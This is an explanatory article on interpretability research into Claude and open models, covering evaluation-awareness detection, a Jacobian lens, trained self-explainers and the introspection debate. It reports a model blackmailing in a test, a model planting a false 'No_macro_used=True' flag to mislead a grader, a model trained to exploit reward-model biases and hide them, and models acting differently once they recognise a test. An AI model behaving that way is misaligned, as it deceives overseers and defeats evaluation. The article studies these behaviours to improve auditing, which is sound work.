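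In the blackmail test, by contrast, more transcripts were flagged from the text than from the activations. The researchers suggest that 50 tokens were too few to catch a suspicion that the model stated only briefly in a response of several thousand tokens. But they also found that NLA explanations didn't mention the suspicion even at tokens right next to the statement. The method can therefore miss a suspicion while the model is writing it down, so a low NLA rate doesn't show that the model failed to recognise a test.

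### A belief with no direct check

We can't tell from Opus 4.6's written reasoning whether it suspected a test, because the reasoning may have left the suspicion out. Asking the model afterwards has problems too. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues note that the model might work out the answer only when asked, from clues it had not combined before, or might not report it honestly.

They therefore varied conditions that should make the model more or less likely to suspect a test, and checked whether the NLA measure changed as expected. Besides comparing evaluations with real use, they rewrote the prompts of eleven evaluations to be more realistic. For example, a chemistry question with four lettered options became a message from someone who had just made a compound and wanted help identifying it. The measure stayed the same or fell on all eleven, though several of the differences were within the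 noise.

For the remaining manipulation, steering, the researchers took the difference between activations on a prompt that says the model is being tested and activations on a similar control prompt, and added or subtracted it at every layer. Adding the difference raised the measure and subtracting it lowered the measure on all six evaluations they sampled for this test, even MMLU and GPQA, where the model never wrote about being tested.

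These results support the claim that the measure rises and falls with something related to recognising a test, but the measure is not a probability. The researchers caution against reading a rate of 20% as the share of cases in which the model thinks someone is testing it, and they recommend using the measure to compare conditions.

The verbalizer's own training may also explain part of the evidence. It began as a copy of Opus 4.6, so it may identify SWE-bench once it has recovered some of the problem from the activation. It would then mention the benchmark more often on evaluations than in real use, and less often after a realistic rewrite, even if the original model had not identified it. The researchers speculate that a verbalizer given a single activation is less able to make such inferences than a model given the whole transcript. Steering is better evidence on this point because it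 changes the activations directly, although it can also change the model's subsequent response.

A model can also recognise a benchmark without acting on that recognition. Showing that a suspicion of being tested kept Opus 4.6 from blackmailing Kyle would require removing the suspicion and seeing whether the behaviour changed.

### A false flag and a language switch

Before releasing Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic found a training transcript in which the model was asked to write a program without macros. The model used one anyway and put the line "No_macro_used=True" at the top of the script. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that the NLA explanations contained explicit reasoning about a presumed grader and described the line as a way to mislead it. The model wrote none of this reasoning in its output.

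Anyone who reads the script can see that the flag is false. The NLA adds an unconfirmed claim about why the model put it there. The earlier experiment, in which researchers edited "reward" to "penalty", suggests that a representation of reward can influence an answer, but it used a different model and a toy task. Intervening on the supposed thoughts about the grader would show whether they led to the false flag.

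The researchers had better confirmation in another case. Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. In one transcript, the NLA explanations referred to Russian long before the reply, and even before the word "vodka" appeared in the prompt. The model still replied in Russian when the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne". Across five transcripts with five different languages, the explanations kept mentioning the language of the coming reply and hardly ever mentioned other foreign languages. The researchers therefore suspected that some training examples had prompts translated into English but responses left in the original language. They searched the training data and found such examples, which is evidence that doesn't depend on the NLA.

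### Auditing a model with a hidden objective

The version of Haiku 3.5 that pursues known errors in reward models lets researchers test auditing methods against a known answer. Its developers trained it on documents about an invented Oxford study listing 52 biases that all reward models supposedly share, such as a preference for recipes that include chocolate. They then taught it to act on 47 of these biases and conceal that it was doing so. An automated auditor succeeded only if it found the common cause of these odd behaviors, rather than just listing them.

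Auditors with an NLA succeeded more often than those with other tools, but most of their attempts still failed. In a typical success, the auditor got the model to add chocolate to a recipe and then found NLA explanations that described this as a known reward-model bias. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that the NLA mainly helped auditors connect an odd habit to its cause, and did not significantly increase the number of habits they found.

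Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) did not reliably help in any configuration. They revealed features for individual biases, such as chocolate in recipes, but none for reward-model bias in general. However, the researchers had not trained the SAE on the documents about the invented study, and earlier auditors had succeeded with an SAE trained on them. The NLA's training texts didn't include those documents either, but its networks began as copies of the altered model.

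When the auditor could search the documents directly, it often found the invented study almost at once, and the NLA didn't help. The choice of layer also mattered, and an auditor who doesn't know what to look for can't tell which layer to choose. The explanations from NLAs trained on a layer two thirds of the way through the model mentioned specific biases but not the general idea, which appeared only with an NLA trained on a layer just before the midpoint.

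Another language model graded the auditors' reports. The researchers extended an existing set of grading rules because it gave too little credit to evidence from inside the model, then adjusted the rules until the resulting grades matched their own on 22 reports. This change seems reasonable, but it favours the kind of evidence an NLA supplies, so the success rates are not directly comparable with those from earlier work.

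### Which contents can be put into words

A model may leave information out of its written reasoning even though it could have included it, or because the information is in a form it can't express. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues (2026) tried to identify the internal contents that a Claude model can put into words.

Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) takes the idea of a global workspace from research on the brain. Global workspace theory holds that information becomes available for report and deliberate thought when it enters a shared space of limited capacity that many specialised processes can draw from. The paper gives the example that people don't notice their brain constantly adjusting their posture, but they can describe a plan for where to go shopping.

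To find similar contents in a language model, the researchers built the Jacobian lens. Unlike the logit lens, it corrects for the way the format of activations changes between layers. At layer l, it averages how a small change in the activation h at position t affects the final-layer activation at that position and all later ones:

J_l = E[∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_l,t] for t′ ≥ t

lens(h_l) = softmax(U · norm(J_l h_l))

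U and norm are the same as in the logit lens. The average runs over positions and a thousand prompts. The result is a ranked list of words that the activation tends to make the model write, now or later.

Averaging across contexts separates a general tendency from an effect in a single context. Suppose strengthening one direction raises the score of "rabbit" by 0.8, 0.6 and 0.7 in three contexts, while strengthening another changes it by 2, −1 and −1. The averages are 0.7 and 0. The second direction produces the largest single increase, but only the first generally prepares the model to write "rabbit".

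The vocabulary has more words than an activation has dimensions, so a sum of enough word directions could reproduce any activation. The researchers therefore define the J-space as the activations that equal a sum of only a few word directions, each in a non-negative amount. The maximum number of directions is partly arbitrary, and they tried different limits.

The method selects directions by their effect on later words, so the model can, as expected, report what it finds. More interestingly, the same directions also took part in other work. When the researchers told Claude Sonnet 4.5 to count to five and introspect deeply, it only counted. While it counted, the lens returned "halfway" and "done", which appear in neither the prompt nor the answer, along with words about thoughts and consciousness. To test whether such contents affect later steps, the researchers can swap an activation's values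 along two word directions and leave everything perpendicular to both unchanged.

Suppressing the whole J-space left the model able to write fluently, parse its input and make many automatic inferences, but it struggled with more complex internal reasoning. Most of the model's features lie outside the J-space, so even a model that wrote down everything it could express would leave out much of the computation behind its answer.

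This study also includes the kind of test the blackmail case lacked. In some safety evaluations, the lens returned words such as "fake" and "fictional". When Gurnee and colleagues removed these representations, the model could show harmful behaviour it had not shown before. This is better evidence that recognising a test affects behaviour than an NLA description alone, though removing a representation can also put the model in a state it would never normally enter.

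In another experiment, the researchers changed the contents by training a model to state ethical principles when someone interrupted it and asked it to reflect. The model then behaved better in uninterrupted conversations, although they had not trained that behaviour directly. The lens returned words such as "honest" and "integrity" in these conversations, and removing the corresponding representations undid most of the improvement.

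The researchers describe the lens as approximate and incomplete. In its basic form it finds only concepts that correspond to a single token, and its results for roughly the first third of the layers are mostly unreadable. They don't claim that language models have the whole architecture that the theory attributes to the brain, and they take no position on whether models have experiences. In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, the neuroscientists Dehaene and Naccache (2026) describe several rounds of discussion with Anthropic's Jack Lindsey before publication, during which the study changed partly in response to their questions. These discussions gave the work expert scrutiny but were not an independent replication.

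### Training models to explain themselves

If a model's own explanations are unreliable, one can try to train better ones. Li, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, used established interpretability methods to produce the correct answers. They trained copies of language models, called explainers, to answer three kinds of question about a fixed target model:

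- What inputs activate a given feature? The correct answers were existing descriptions of SAE features.
- What happens to the output if one replaces a given activation with one from another prompt? Activation patching supplied the answers.
- What happens if one deletes the hint from a multiple-choice question? The researchers ran the target with and without it.

They then compared a target's own copy with a copy of another model trained on the same data. The feature scores are a judge's ratings out of 100, and the other scores are the percentage of explanations that exactly matched the correct answer.

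| Task | Target model | Copy of the target | Copy of another model | Target without this training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Describing features | Llama-3.1-8B | 76 | 70 (Qwen3-8B) | 40 |
| Predicting the result of patching | Qwen3-8B | 64 | 54 (Llama-3.1-8B) | 5 |
| Predicting the result of deleting a hint | Qwen3-8B | 83 | 58 (Llama-3.1-8B) | 9 |

Training helped, and the copy of the target did best in each row. Trained on only 0.8% of the available features, the Llama explainer reached 71% of its final score on one measure of description quality. Before training, Qwen predicted that the hint would change the answer in only 8.6% of cases, although the researchers had chosen the questions so that it changed about half of the answers.

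The training answers for the last two tasks are particularly reliable because the researchers measured what the target did. Feature descriptions are less certain. By one measure, the explainer's descriptions predicted when features were active slightly better than the descriptions it was trained on. The researchers attributed this to errors in the training descriptions.

Li, Guo and colleagues interpret the advantage of the target's copy as privileged access, by which they mean that a model can learn to explain its own computations better than another model can. In the earlier tests of verbalizers, the term meant information in an explanation that one couldn't learn by prompting the model.

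The researchers' own results suggest that how well a model explains the target depends on how similar their activations are. Llama-3-8B, an earlier version of the target, described the target's features as well as the target's copy did. When the explainers described whole activations, those two scored 49 and 50 out of 100, while the much larger Llama-3.1-70B scored 13. Its activations have a different size, so the researchers had to insert a linear map between the two models. When they trained this map beforehand to align the activations, the larger model's score rose to 34.

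### The objection that this is not introspection

Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, argue that a model's advantage in explaining its own activations follows from the architecture. The model's layers already work with activations in its own format, while another model has to learn to translate them. On this view, the advantage is not evidence of introspection.

Under one proposal, a model's report must meet two conditions to count as introspection in a strong sense. The report must depend on internal states in a way that nobody could reproduce from the input alone. It must also come from a representation about another representation, such as "I produced this answer by guessing". Accuracy doesn't show that a report meets the second condition. For example, a rule that prints "my activations were altered" whenever an activation is unusually large could be right nearly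 every time without representing anything about its own processing.

In the hint task, accurate predictions might arise without self-inspection. An explainer that starts as a copy of Qwen could work out what Qwen would answer without the hint, then report whether that differs from the hinted answer. Singh and colleagues raise the same possibility for earlier experiments in which models predicted their own behaviour. This method gives a model an advantage over outsiders, but it only requires the model to answer the question again.

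Singh and colleagues also tested two other kinds of evidence for introspection. In one, researchers sort sentences into two groups according to a model's activations and check whether the model can learn the grouping from examples. Simple classifiers given only the initial word vectors did as well as the models, so the models' success no longer counts as evidence that they have access to their activations. When the sentences were instead grouped by an arbitrary direction in the activations, unrelated to the sentences' meaning, the models' accuracy fell almost to what one would get by always choosing the more common group. This failure doesn't show that the models have no access to that direction, because an arbitrary direction may be hard to learn from examples.

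The other test came from Lindsey, who reported in 2025 that Claude models could sometimes detect when he had added the vector for a concept to their activations. Singh and colleagues couldn't test those models, so they used two open ones, Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen-3-32B, and got similar results with few false alarms. They then used a prompt to tell each model to be obsessed with a concept, without adding a vector to its activations. Both models still often reported an injected thought. When the researchers offered "the prompt was manipulated" as a separate answer, neither model could reliably tell the two kinds of manipulation apart. The models seem to detect that something is unusual without being able to tell whether someone has changed their activations.

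This criticism doesn't rule out accurate self-reports. Plunkett and colleagues trained GPT-4o and a smaller version to choose between options, such as flats or refrigerators, on behalf of 100 invented people. Singh and colleagues call this the most carefully controlled positive result. Random numbers determined how much each person cared about five attributes, and these numbers never appeared in the training text. The models' reports of how they weighed the attributes correlated at about 0.5 with the weights their choices revealed, and at about 0.75 after training on examples of accurate reports. Versions that had not learned the choices couldn't guess the weights. However, the models may have stored facts about their preferences during training and recalled these instead of observing a decision as they made it.

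For many purposes, this difference doesn't matter. Someone who wants to know whether a hint changed an answer can use a trained explainer's prediction regardless of how the explainer produced it, and can check the prediction by deleting the hint. The difference matters more for a statement such as "I suspected that this was a test". Researchers can't determine whether that statement is true from any single run of the model, so they can't train or test an explainer on it in the same way. An explainer that predicts the effects of hints by answering the question again could be right about nearly all of them and still be unreliable when it reports a suspicion.
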